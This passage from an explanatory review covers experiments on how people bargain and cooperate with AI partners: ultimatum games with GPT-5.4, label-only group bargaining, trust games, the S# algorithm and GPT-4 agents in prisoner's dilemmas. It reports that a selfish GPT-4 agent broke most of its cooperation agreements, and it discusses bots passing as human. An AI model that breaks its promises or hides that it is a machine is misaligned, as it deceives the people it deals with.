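| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |
| 40 | practically always | 60 |
| 50 | practically always | 50 |

Offers in the middle and upper thirties earn the most, and participants offered 38 on average. A person who cared only about money and knew what the AI would accept would have offered about the same. Individual offers varied, and the AI refused about 15 per cent of them, so not everyone had found the best offer.

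People also seem to have been learning how little they could offer. In every treatment, opening offers fell by about 0.9 points a round, or about 8 points from the first round to the last, which is twice the gap between offers to humans and offers to the AI. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had faced humans were more likely to say they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. Those who had faced the AI were slightly more likely to say they had looked for the lowest offer it would accept, but that difference was only marginally significant. If people expect a human, but not a machine, to punish a low offer, even a selfish proposer will offer the human more.

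A dictator game would help to separate the two explanations. The dictator-game experiment described earlier suggests that people care who gets the machine's money when their offers can't be refused. In the Osaka experiment offers could be refused, and naming a beneficiary raised the average offer by only 0.2 points after adjustment. But the experiment is too small to show that proposers ignored the beneficiary. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 3 points to an increase of 3.5, and an increase that large would close most of the gap with human partners.

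### The same pattern with only a label

A much larger experiment also found lower offers, although all its players were human. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had groups of three people divide 12 points over ten rounds. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, but didn't know their own label. Any two players could settle the division without the third by holding the same proposal for ten seconds. The value of each point fell from 25.5 pence at the start of a round to nothing after two minutes. The analysis covers 2,234 participants.

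When players whom the others saw as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first proposed an average of 3.3 points for the supposed human, 2.4 for the supposed AI and about 6.3 for themselves. Each proposer set both opponents' amounts in a single offer, so differences in generosity between proposers cannot explain the gap. Across all proposers in groups with both labels, the estimated gap was 0.73 points, or 6 per cent of the total, compared with about 4 per cent in Osaka.

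The labels also affected what players earned. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI made 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence made by those labelled as human. Players labelled as AI were included in the final deal slightly less often, in 83.5 per cent of rounds compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled as human. But most of the gap in earnings came from smaller payments when they were included, and they earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

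A proposer needed only one partner, so a low offer to the supposed AI could be part of an attempt to make a deal with the other player. The 6 per cent therefore isn't directly comparable with the Osaka figure. The experiment does show that a label alone can lower offers, and the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, even though the people behind the AI labels played under the same rules as everyone else. Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell whether proposers cared less about an AI's earnings or expected an AI to settle for less. That expectation could sustain itself, because a player who accepts a low offer rather than risk being left out will appear to confirm it.

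These results count as a response to AI only if the participants believed the labels, and about 9 per cent said at the end that they had doubted them. Nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group dropped out or failed one of the checks, and the paper does not report whether this happened more often under one label than the other.

### Equal refusal rates, unequal offers

In Osaka, people accepted 85.3 per cent of unfair offers from humans and 86.0 per cent of those from the AI, but the offers differed. The AI opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Unfair offers from humans averaged about 39, but some were in the thirties or lower, where people have more reason to refuse. Fu and colleagues adjusted for the size of the offer and still found no difference. However, because the AI's offers barely varied, the adjustment depends on acceptance rising with the offer in the same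 way for both kinds of partner. A better test would compare how people respond to 40-point offers from humans and from the AI.

The most that player 2 could get by refusing the opening offer is all 100 points in stage 2, which would be worth 40. Nobody can therefore gain by refusing an offer of 40, and a person who does so must have another reason. In all 18 refusals of AI offers, the person's own counteroffer would have been worth less to them than the offer they refused, compared with 11 of 15 refusals of human offers. Fu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant but warn that the numbers are small. The AI's fixed offer of 40 also practically guarantees the result, because anyone who refuses it and then offers the AI even one point must end with less than 40.

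The people who refused also proposed unequal splits. Their counteroffers to the AI averaged 19 points, which would have left them with 81, worth 32 after the delay. They gave up at least 8 points for the chance to finish well ahead of the AI, whose own offer would have put it ahead of them.

GPT-5.4 probably offered 40 so consistently to avoid refusals. When the researchers reran the prompt and asked for reasons, the model mostly cited the losses from delay and the responder's incentive to settle early, and rarely fairness. In one reply it calculated that the responder would do better to accept any offer of at least 17 than to refuse, then offered 40 to make acceptance more attractive. Araujo and Uhlig found that language models made generous offers in the ultimatum game for the same reason. As a responder, though, GPT-5.4 refused 70 per cent of offers of 24, when its usual counteroffer would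 have earned it only 16. The people in this experiment were therefore not bargaining with the perfectly selfish player that the theory assumes.

The sample is also too small to show that people treat the two kinds of offer alike. If every response were independent, the margin of error on the difference between 85.3 and 86.0 per cent would be about 9 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each participant answered about five opening offers and the responses are therefore not independent.

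Experience may also matter. In the last five rounds, people were significantly less likely to accept unfair offers from humans than from the AI, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that participants came to see unfair offers from humans as intentional and those from the AI as less so. People may also have learned that the AI would offer 40 every time and stopped protesting. Very few people were still refusing AI offers by then, so the estimates for these rounds are unreliable.

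### When a person gets the AI's points

People refused 3 of 126 unfair offers from the AI when there was a human beneficiary, compared with 18 of 129 when there was not. Fu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the test treats every response as independent, and a few people who refused repeatedly could account for most of the 18 refusals. The effect is still significant in a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person, but only at the 5 per cent level.

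Fu and colleagues describe the effect as a partial return of the social concerns that people have towards other humans. However, acceptance under the rule rose to 98 per cent, well above the 85 per cent for human offers, which suggests that the rule did more than make the AI seem like a person. One likely reason is that the beneficiary had not made the offer. Refusing a person's unfair split punishes the one who was greedy, whereas refusing an AI's split when someone else collects the points takes money from a bystander.

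The payment rule changed other things too. In the round chosen for payment, participants had a 50 per cent chance of receiving their own points. Otherwise they received the points that an AI in the same role had earned against another participant. This had several consequences:

- A participant's own points were worth half as much on average, so refusing 40 points cost only 20 in expectation. That should have led to more refusals, and therefore cannot explain why there were fewer.
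- Participants now had an interest in how other people treated the AI. Someone who hoped that others would accept its offers might have felt obliged to do the same. That would be a form of reciprocity among participants rather than concern for whoever received the money.
- The instructions did not state directly that the AI's points could go to somebody else. They said that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and participants had to work out the rest.

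Most participants apparently knew that the AI's earnings could affect another participant. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known this, although the question itself told them so. Fifteen said the rule had not influenced their decisions much. A cleaner experiment would keep each participant's payment rule unchanged and give the AI's points to a person who took no part in the bargaining.

According to Fu and colleagues, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people in a one-shot ultimatum game did not distinguish strongly between human and algorithmic opponents overall, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Godazgar and colleagues, however, found little sign that having a person behind the AI helps. Half of their groups read that a player labelled as AI might be acting for a human who had delegated the decisions. The human label was worth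 14.8 pence a round in these groups and 16.0 pence in groups that read about independent AI agents. The estimated difference was close to zero, though a modest difference remains possible.

These results are easier to reconcile if it matters whether people are making an offer or responding to one. In the Osaka experiment, refusing an offer would at least delay the payment and reduce the beneficiary's possible gain. A player in the three-person game could give some of the supposed AI's points to someone else without reducing the total. In both experiments, reminding people that a person stood to gain had no clear effect on how much they offered, so the evidence for a beneficiary effect comes mainly from whether they accepted offers.

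### Why the ultimatum studies disagree

In an early study of the ultimatum game, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people rejected unfair offers from a human more often than unfair offers from a computer, according to *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. But people also rejected many unequal offers from the computer, even though no human partner would have received the larger share, so they cannot have been doing so only to punish a greedy person.

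Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found the reverse. In a 21-round ultimatum game, participants were more likely to reject offers that gave them the smaller share when the offers came from an AI than when they came from a human. They were less likely to reject offers that gave them the larger share when those came from the AI. Participants therefore seem to have been more bothered by getting less than an AI than by getting less than a person, and less bothered by getting more than an AI than by getting more than a person.

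One difference that could explain why this pattern did not appear in Osaka is the size of the offers. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of fairness, published in 1999, supposes that people lose some satisfaction for every point by which another player is ahead of them. Call this loss α. Accepting *x* points out of 100 then gives a responder a value of

*x* − α × (100 − 2*x*),

while refusing gives zero. The responder refuses an offer of 40 only if α is above 2, but refuses an offer of 20 if α is above ⅓. Suppose that someone has an α of 0.3 towards humans and 0.5 towards AIs. This person accepts 20 points from a human and refuses 20 from an AI, but accepts 40 from either. An experiment in which the AI always offers 40 could not detect the difference.

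Players in the Osaka game could also make a counteroffer after refusing, which responders in an ultimatum game cannot do. A player who turned down 40 points could propose keeping 60 and giving the AI 40. If the AI accepted, both would end up with 24, because delay reduced the player's points more than the AI's. The player could therefore get an equal result by giving up 16 points, whereas refusing 40 points in an ultimatum game means giving up all 40 to leave both sides with zero. This may be why people in Osaka turned down about 14 per cent of the AI's unfair offers, nearly all of which were for 40 points, although responders in ultimatum games between people almost always accept that much.

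The type of machine has also changed since 2003. A computer that displays a number is easy to treat as a random device, while Borthakur and colleagues present their study as one about social AI entities. People may resent a low offer more if they think something chose it. But intentions could affect people's responses in either direction, since Fu and colleagues use the AI's apparent lack of intentions to explain why people came to accept its offers more readily than a human's. Neither experiment varied how intentional the machine seemed while keeping its offers the same.

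People may also accept an AI's offer but still prefer not to bargain with one. Fu and colleagues report that Erlei and colleagues (2022) found many responders preferred a human opponent even when this choice cost them money. The Osaka participants could not choose their partners, so their acceptance rates would not have shown any such aversion. In a 2025 study by Sondern and colleagues, people who imagined job negotiations likewise expected to trust an AI negotiator less and to be less satisfied with the experience. Giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. An employer that counted only completed deals would miss the candidates who would rather negotiate elsewhere.

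### Bargaining over wholesale prices

Chen and Huang (2026) had people act as retailers and bargain with LLM suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity, rather than over how to divide a fixed sum. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, outcomes in most conditions resembled established benchmarks from bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the LLM suppliers secured higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

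Inventory risk means the retailer has to pay for goods that may not sell. Suppose a supplier makes an item for $4 and the retailer can sell it for $10. A wholesale price of $7 appears to divide the gain equally, with $3 for each side. But if the retailer orders 100 items and sells only 60, it pays $700 and takes in $600, while the supplier still earns $300. To do as well as the supplier, a retailer who bears this risk has to get the supplier to accept a lower price.

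A retailer who can only send prices and quantities has no way to explain this. That may be why the LLM's advantage appeared in the condition without free conversation, though the results do not establish the cause. Another possible explanation is that people defer to an algorithm's prices. Shen and Jin (2024) found in hypothetical shopping negotiations that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. A retailer who assumes that the supplier's price already reflects the risk would have less reason to bargain.

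LLMs don't always gain from exchanging offers without conversation. In the Osaka results, people moving first earned 56 points against GPT-5.4 and 51 against other people. The delay costs favoured the first mover, the model accepted offers in the upper thirties, and participants had ten rounds to discover this. The supply-chain retailers, in contrast, carried a risk that their opponent did not.

The instructions given to the AI can matter as much as the structure of the game. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles by having people act as suppliers to a buyer built on ChatGPT. The buyer got better terms with a competitive prompt, but suppliers trusted it more with a collaborative one. In Osaka, GPT-5.4 had only the rules and an instruction to earn points, without the tuning a company would do before letting an agent bargain for it. A harder-bargaining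 version that opened at 20 would have tested people's willingness to refuse an AI much more severely than one that opened at 40.

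## Do people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine?

People often cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, most clearly when cooperating means giving up money they could keep. They are about as willing to trust a machine as a person, but less willing to reciprocate when a machine cooperates. Most of this evidence comes from games without free conversation, where players know only whether their partner is labeled a human or a machine and what moves it makes.

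### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) considers two reasons why people might cooperate less with a machine. They might defect to protect themselves because they expect it to act selfishly, or they might exploit it because they expect it to cooperate. To tell these apart, the researchers had people from an online labour market play one-shot games for money and predict their partner's move. Participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI. The AI's choices copied earlier human play in each game, so both kinds of partner behaved alike.

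This trust game gave each player a single choice. The first player could end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

In the other three games, both players chose at the same moment:

- The prisoner's dilemma paid 70 points each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, and 100 to a lone defector, whose partner got nothing.
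- Chicken differs in that mutual defection is the worst result, with zero for both. A player who expects the partner to defect does better to cooperate and take 20 points.
- In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays 100 each and defecting pays a safe 50, while someone who cooperates alone gets nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
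|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The largest gap by far is among second players in the trust game. They already knew that their partner had trusted them, so doubts about whether a machine would cooperate cannot explain why so few reciprocated when the partner was an AI. Ending the game at once earns the first player 30 points, so trusting is better on average only if the second player cooperates more than 43 per cent of the time (0.43 × 70 = 30). At the rates in the table, a person who trusted these participants would earn about 53 points on average, while an AI would earn only 24, less than if it had ended the game.

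The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A later prisoner's dilemma experiment by Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found no significant difference between human and AI partners, according to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026).

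The researchers used the Stag Hunt game to test whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who expects the AI to cooperate can finish 50 points ahead of it by defecting, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Few people defected in this situation, and the overall gap of 6 percentage points between cooperation rates with humans and with AI was not significant. Among those who expected cooperation, 98 per cent cooperated with a human and 91 per cent with an AI. The researchers attribute this difference to people being less sure of their prediction about the AI.

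In the trust game, the first player may trust the second for selfish reasons, so repaying that trust is not necessarily repaying a kindness. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a longer game in which the second player could put money at risk with nothing extra to gain. The first player then chose between splitting $2 equally and keeping it all. When the partner had taken this risk, 43 per cent of people paired with a human shared the money, compared with 22 per cent of those paired with an AI. People who kept everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was an AI.

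### The cost of disclosure

A one-shot game cannot show whether people would cooperate more with a machine after seeing it play well. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, using S++, the learning algorithm introduced earlier. They had 698 people play a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds with either a person or S++. They told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

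Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of their choices with the bot and 41 per cent with a human, averaged across their beliefs about whether the partner was human. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. But participants who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not it was one. Participants therefore cooperated more with a bot they took for a human than with an actual human, but they cooperated less with a bot they knew was a bot until late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to a similar level.

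In the first round, the label made no significant difference, possibly because a selfish player has a reason to start a long game by cooperating. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, even if it had cooperated in every previous round.

Their reluctance also affected how the bot played, because a learning machine can become less cooperative when people cooperate less with it. S++ keeps a target for its own payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that target falls. Defections lowered the target, and it fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot.

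The researchers also told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. This advice had essentially no effect on the participants' behavior.

### Less generosity, similar trust

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 162 studies comparing people's responses to human and artificial partners. Of these, 146 supplied the 468 effect sizes in their meta-analysis, which covers 23 kinds of response. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means less of the behaviour with an artificial partner. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The results closest to bargaining are these:

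| Response | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

If responses follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that the average person with an artificial partner is less generous than about 74 per cent of people with a human partner. But neither strategic choices in economic games nor trust differed significantly between artificial and human partners.

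These results are compatible because the measures capture different motives. Prosocial behaviour includes sharing in a dictator game, where a selfish player would give nothing. But a selfish player may still trust a partner, cooperate in a repeated game or make a generous ultimatum offer. Someone who doesn't care about machines but expects them to behave as people do will still trust them. *Algorithm exploitation* found both patterns in its trust game. First players, who could gain from trusting, treated humans and AIs alike, while second players, who could only lose by cooperating, cooperated less with AIs.

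The result for strategic behaviour is still consistent with a small penalty. In a one-shot game where half the players cooperate, a *g* of −0.09 amounts to a gap of about 4 percentage points, and the lower end of the interval amounts to about 9 points. The 13-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma is larger than either. However, the category pools different kinds of games, so averaging could obscure a real penalty in some of them if others have none.

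When the two sides' goals were opposed, as they often are in bargaining, people were more satisfied after dealing with an artificial partner than with a human one (*g* = 0.49, from six studies). They were about equally satisfied with both in cooperative tasks. Some people may find it easier to bargain with a partner they cannot offend.

The meta-analysis includes no experiments with generative AI, because none that Zhou and colleagues found in their February 2024 search met their criteria. Most of the agents ran on fixed rules or earlier machine learning, or had a hidden person operating them. Most studies also covered a single encounter, largely with Western participants. In a more recent review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) still call lower cooperation with machines a recurrent finding, though they add that AI does not consistently weaken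 or strengthen cooperation.

### What shrinks the penalty

Makovi and colleagues tested whether the incentives that sustain cooperation between people also work when people believe their partners are machines. They had 1,988 people play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four humans. In some groups, they told each participant that the other three were machines, so any difference between groups came from that belief alone.

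The researchers varied what participants could see and do after each round. The table gives the machine penalty in tokens contributed per round:

| What participants could see and do | Machine penalty, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| See the group total only | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and pay to reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and pay to punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
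| See contributions and pay to do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions by similar amounts whether partners were labelled human or machine, so the gap between the two remained. When players had both tools, the gap was no longer detectable. People who thought they were playing with machines contributed 1.8 tokens more than when they had only one tool. Those who thought they were playing with humans contributed about 1 token less, though that drop could be chance. More than a third of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from people cooperating less with supposed humans. The interval for the gap with both tools also includes a penalty of 2 tokens for supposed machines, so the experiment does not establish that the gap closed completely.

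The researchers suggest a mechanism, which they found only after looking at the data. When only rewards were possible, people who received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. They did not do this with supposed humans. When punishment was also possible, the testing stopped. The threat seems to have been enough, since punishment rates were only between 2 and 4 per cent in every condition. But the rewards and punishments all came from human players, and people might react differently if an actual AI fined them.

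Mutzner and colleagues found no meaningful drop in cooperation when a group member was labelled as an AI. They analysed data from 236 people who played a ten-round public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. The bot was labelled as either a human or an AI, and players saw only the group's total contribution. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels. The 90 per cent interval, −3.75 to 2.95, was within the 5-token margin that the researchers treated as negligible.

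They had not registered this test or its margin in advance, and their model does not account for group members influencing one another. That omission probably matters little. If the average contributions of two group members had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −4.4 to 3.6 and still fit within the margin.

A bigger limitation is that participants barely responded to the fourth player. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round, some contributed nothing, and others matched the group's average, but people's contributions did not differ significantly between these types of bot. If the bot's behaviour had so little effect, its label was unlikely to have much.

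Mutzner and colleagues suggest that anonymous totals may have hidden what the AI did, or that the human majority may have kept cooperation going. The experiment by Makovi and colleagues supports the second explanation. In its first condition, participants also saw only a total, yet they cooperated clearly less when told that all three partners were machines. When additional groups were told that only one or two of the others were machines, cooperation was no different from that in groups labelled as entirely human. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people cooperate normally with an AI in the group as long as other humans are there too.

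### Why people hold back

People expect slightly less cooperation from an AI than from a human, but this explains little of the gap in one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59 per cent of participants expected a human to cooperate and 52 per cent expected an AI to. If 59 per cent had expected the AI to cooperate, and people had otherwise chosen as they did, cooperation with the AI would have risen only from 36 to about 38 per cent. Karpus and colleagues also note that people cooperate less with members of other social groups mainly because they expect less cooperation from them, so treating an AI as an outsider would not produce the pattern seen here. Expectations may matter more in long games, where someone who thinks a bot will not respond to cooperation has less reason to offer it.

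Weaker guilt fits the evidence better. In the last of the games by Karpus and colleagues, 28 of 49 people exploited a human and 40 of 51 exploited an AI. Those who exploited a human reported more guilt than those who exploited an AI, even though the people most prone to guilt may have held back from exploiting a human. However, participants reported their feelings only after choosing. They may have exploited the AI because they expected to feel no guilt, or they may have done so for other reasons and felt no guilt because they saw nothing wrong with it.

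One such reason is that no person loses when a machine is not paid. The results from mixed groups fit this explanation well. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so two other people still gained 0.75 tokens between them when the group included an AI. If all the other members are supposedly machines, no other person gains unless someone receives the machines' earnings.

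But people do not always cooperate more when someone else benefits from the AI's earnings. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game with an AI whose earnings went to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it. An institution may be too remote to arouse much sympathy, and the bargaining experiments gave mixed results for named human beneficiaries. An experiment that varied who received the AI's money and measured guilt could separate the two explanations better than any of these studies.

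Karpus and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that people cooperate with each other because each sees the other giving something up and feels bound to do the same. A machine programmed to cooperate has resisted no temptation, so people may feel they owe it nothing. This would explain why good play alone did not win people over in the fifty-round game. No one has tested this explanation directly yet, and it predicts much the same behaviour as the weaker-guilt explanation.

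### Hiding the machine

If people cooperate less because they are told their partner is a machine, one remedy is not to tell them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot discriminate. But they note that a bot cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting bots deceive them. Karpus and colleagues add that people who are never sure whether they are dealing with a person might begin to treat other people worse as well.

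Makovi and colleagues report that attempts to make machines more humanlike with eyes, emotional displays and humanoid bodies have not been very effective. This approach would avoid the deception because people would still be told they were dealing with a machine. When the disclosure experiment was published, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped people would have a right to know this in most situations, and at least wherever an interaction could harm them.

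Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A narrower Californian law, in force since 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company whose bot negotiates with European customers therefore cannot lawfully avoid the ten-point loss by hiding that the bot is an AI.

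## Do promises and other messages make people cooperate with an AI?

Messages make people cooperate much more with an AI they will play with again. In an experiment with GPT-5.2, one conversation before the game raised people's cooperation rate from 49 to 84 per cent. When people have a new partner in every round, they agree to cooperate with an AI at least as often as with a person, but then break most of those agreements. The machine penalty found in games without conversation therefore does not reliably predict how people treat an AI that can talk to them.

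### Why a costless message can matter

The GPT-5.2 experiment, *Playing Against the Machine*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the other player earns 0. After each round the game continues with a probability of 0.80, so it lasts five rounds on average.

As in the repeated dilemma worked through earlier, a selfish player does best to cooperate with someone who uses grim trigger (defecting for good after one defection) if another round is likely enough. With a continuation probability of *p*, steady cooperation earns an average total of 30 ÷ (1 − *p*), while defecting earns 37 + 17*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Cooperating pays at least as well when

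30 ≥ 37 × (1 − *p*) + 17 × *p*,

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 7/20, or 0.35. The experiment's 0.80 is far above this threshold. At that value, cooperating earns 150 points and defecting 105.

But this calculation applies only if the partner is willing to cooperate. Against someone who always defects, a grim-trigger player earns 68 points, while a player who defects from the start earns 85. Starting with cooperation gains 45 points against a grim-trigger player and loses 17 against a constant defector, so cooperating first is worth the risk if the chance of facing a grim-trigger player is above 17 ÷ (17 + 45), or about 27 per cent.

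A message can help even two selfish players by changing their estimates of how likely the other is to cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria here. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that theory allows so many outcomes in such games that only experiments can show how people will play. A player who puts the chance of the partner cooperating at 20 per cent should defect, but should cooperate if a proposal to do so raises that estimate to 40 per cent.

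Promises can also increase cooperation because people are reluctant to break their word. *Playing Against the Machine* cites earlier research in which group discussion sharply reduced defection, largely because people committed to cooperating and then did so. This reluctance could increase cooperation even in a single round, where a selfish player would make the promise and defect anyway. However, people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine, so they may be less likely to keep a promise to an AI than one to a person.

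A threat only works if there is a later round in which the player can carry it out. Threats can also be hard to believe, because punishing a partner usually means giving up the chance to restore cooperation. An AI that announces a threat can make the penalty for defecting clear before anyone incurs it. But none of these messages will have much effect unless people believe them, and people who play long enough will notice if the AI doesn't do what it said.

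### S#, an algorithm that announces its plan

Researchers tested this idea before language models could hold a useful conversation. A typical learning algorithm of the time stored its strategy as low-level numerical values that researchers could not easily translate into a statement such as "I will cooperate if you do". In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) noticed that S++, the algorithm later used in the disclosure experiment, avoids this problem because it switches among ready-made strategies, each with a plan that a person can understand.

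S++ had already done well against other programs. In computer tournaments covering the 144 types of two-player game mentioned earlier, Crandall and colleagues compared it with 24 other algorithms on six measures. It ranked first or second on every measure, whether games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They added messages to S++ and called the result S#, pronounced "S sharp". It works as follows:

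1. Before the game, S# uses the payoffs to compute a set of "experts". Each expert is a strategy or a simple learning method that can choose a move in any situation the game allows.
2. S# estimates the highest average payoff that each expert could achieve. It keeps only the experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable.
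3. It checks which of these experts have plans that agree with the partner's last proposal. If none do, it ignores the proposal and returns to the full list from step 2.
4. It selects one of the remaining experts by a rule that looks for a satisfactory strategy rather than the best possible one. That expert's plan also determines which messages S# sends, from a fixed list of phrases.
5. It follows the expert for *m* rounds, then updates its aspiration level and returns to step 2.

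If α is the old aspiration level and *r* is the average payoff over those *m* rounds, the new level is

λ^*m* × α + (1 − λ^*m*) × *r*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 0.60 for mutual cooperation and 0.20 for mutual defection, and suppose that S# starts with an aspiration of 0.70. Steady cooperation cannot earn that much, so S# leaves it out. If S# then earns only 0.20 a round and λ^*m* is 0.8, its aspiration falls to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60. Steady cooperation is now good enough. If the partner has just proposed it, S# sets aside the experts whose plans conflict with the proposal.

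S# usually does what it has announced because the same expert produces both the message and the move. It can still depart from what it announced when its payoffs are lower than expected, but one part of the program does not send friendly messages while another is set to defect.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants in total. In the last one, 66 people played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a game called Alternator, in which players do best by taking turns. They played against one another and against S#, and in some conditions both sides could send messages at the start of each round. People had to choose their messages from the same list of phrases as S#.

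Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and helped partners start cooperating sooner. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise, yet participants' ratings suggested that S# used messages about as effectively as people. An early version of S#, which could send messages but not respond to them, also earned more by sending them in a game about sharing blocks. There, an equal division gave each player 18 points a round, but taking turns getting 40 and 10 points averaged 25 each. Just announcing a plan seems to have helped people find the better arrangement.

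Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people. People often defected after cooperation had begun, which nearly always reduced their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke their commitments. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have cooperated almost as often as S# pairs if everyone had kept their commitments and continued to cooperate once both players had started.

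The study did not test the machine penalty, because participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. People already cooperated with S++, which is S# without messages, as often as they cooperated with one another, so there was no gap for messages to close. Messages raised cooperation by a similar proportion with both kinds of partner, and many participants could not tell which kind they had. *Playing Against the Machine* nonetheless treats the study as evidence that the ability to communicate raises cooperation with machines to human levels.

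### Agreements with a partner one never meets again

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in China and told half of them whether they were playing with humans or "intelligent machines". The other half knew only that a partner might be either. The results below come from the 576 students who were told.

Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time, so no one could reward or punish another player later. Before choosing, each partner sent two free-form messages. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10.

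Each AI partner used GPT-4 with one of three instructions. The cooperative agent was told to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own payoff. The fair agent was told to value fairness and both players' payoffs, but to put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. All the agents then worked through the same questions about the payoffs and the conversation. The prompts did not specify which move to make or whether to keep an agreement.

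Here are the results, with 144 students in each group:

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements people broke | Agreements the AI broke | People's cooperation compared with a human partner, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −4 points (−13 to +5) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | −17 points (−26 to −8) |
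| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −27 points (−36 to −17) |

People cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative agent than with a human, and 0.97 less with the selfish agent. Only the fair agent received about as much cooperation as a human, with a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. However, the data are also consistent with people cooperating up to 13 percentage points less with the fair agent, which is as large as the gap Karpus and colleagues found in a prisoner's dilemma without messages.

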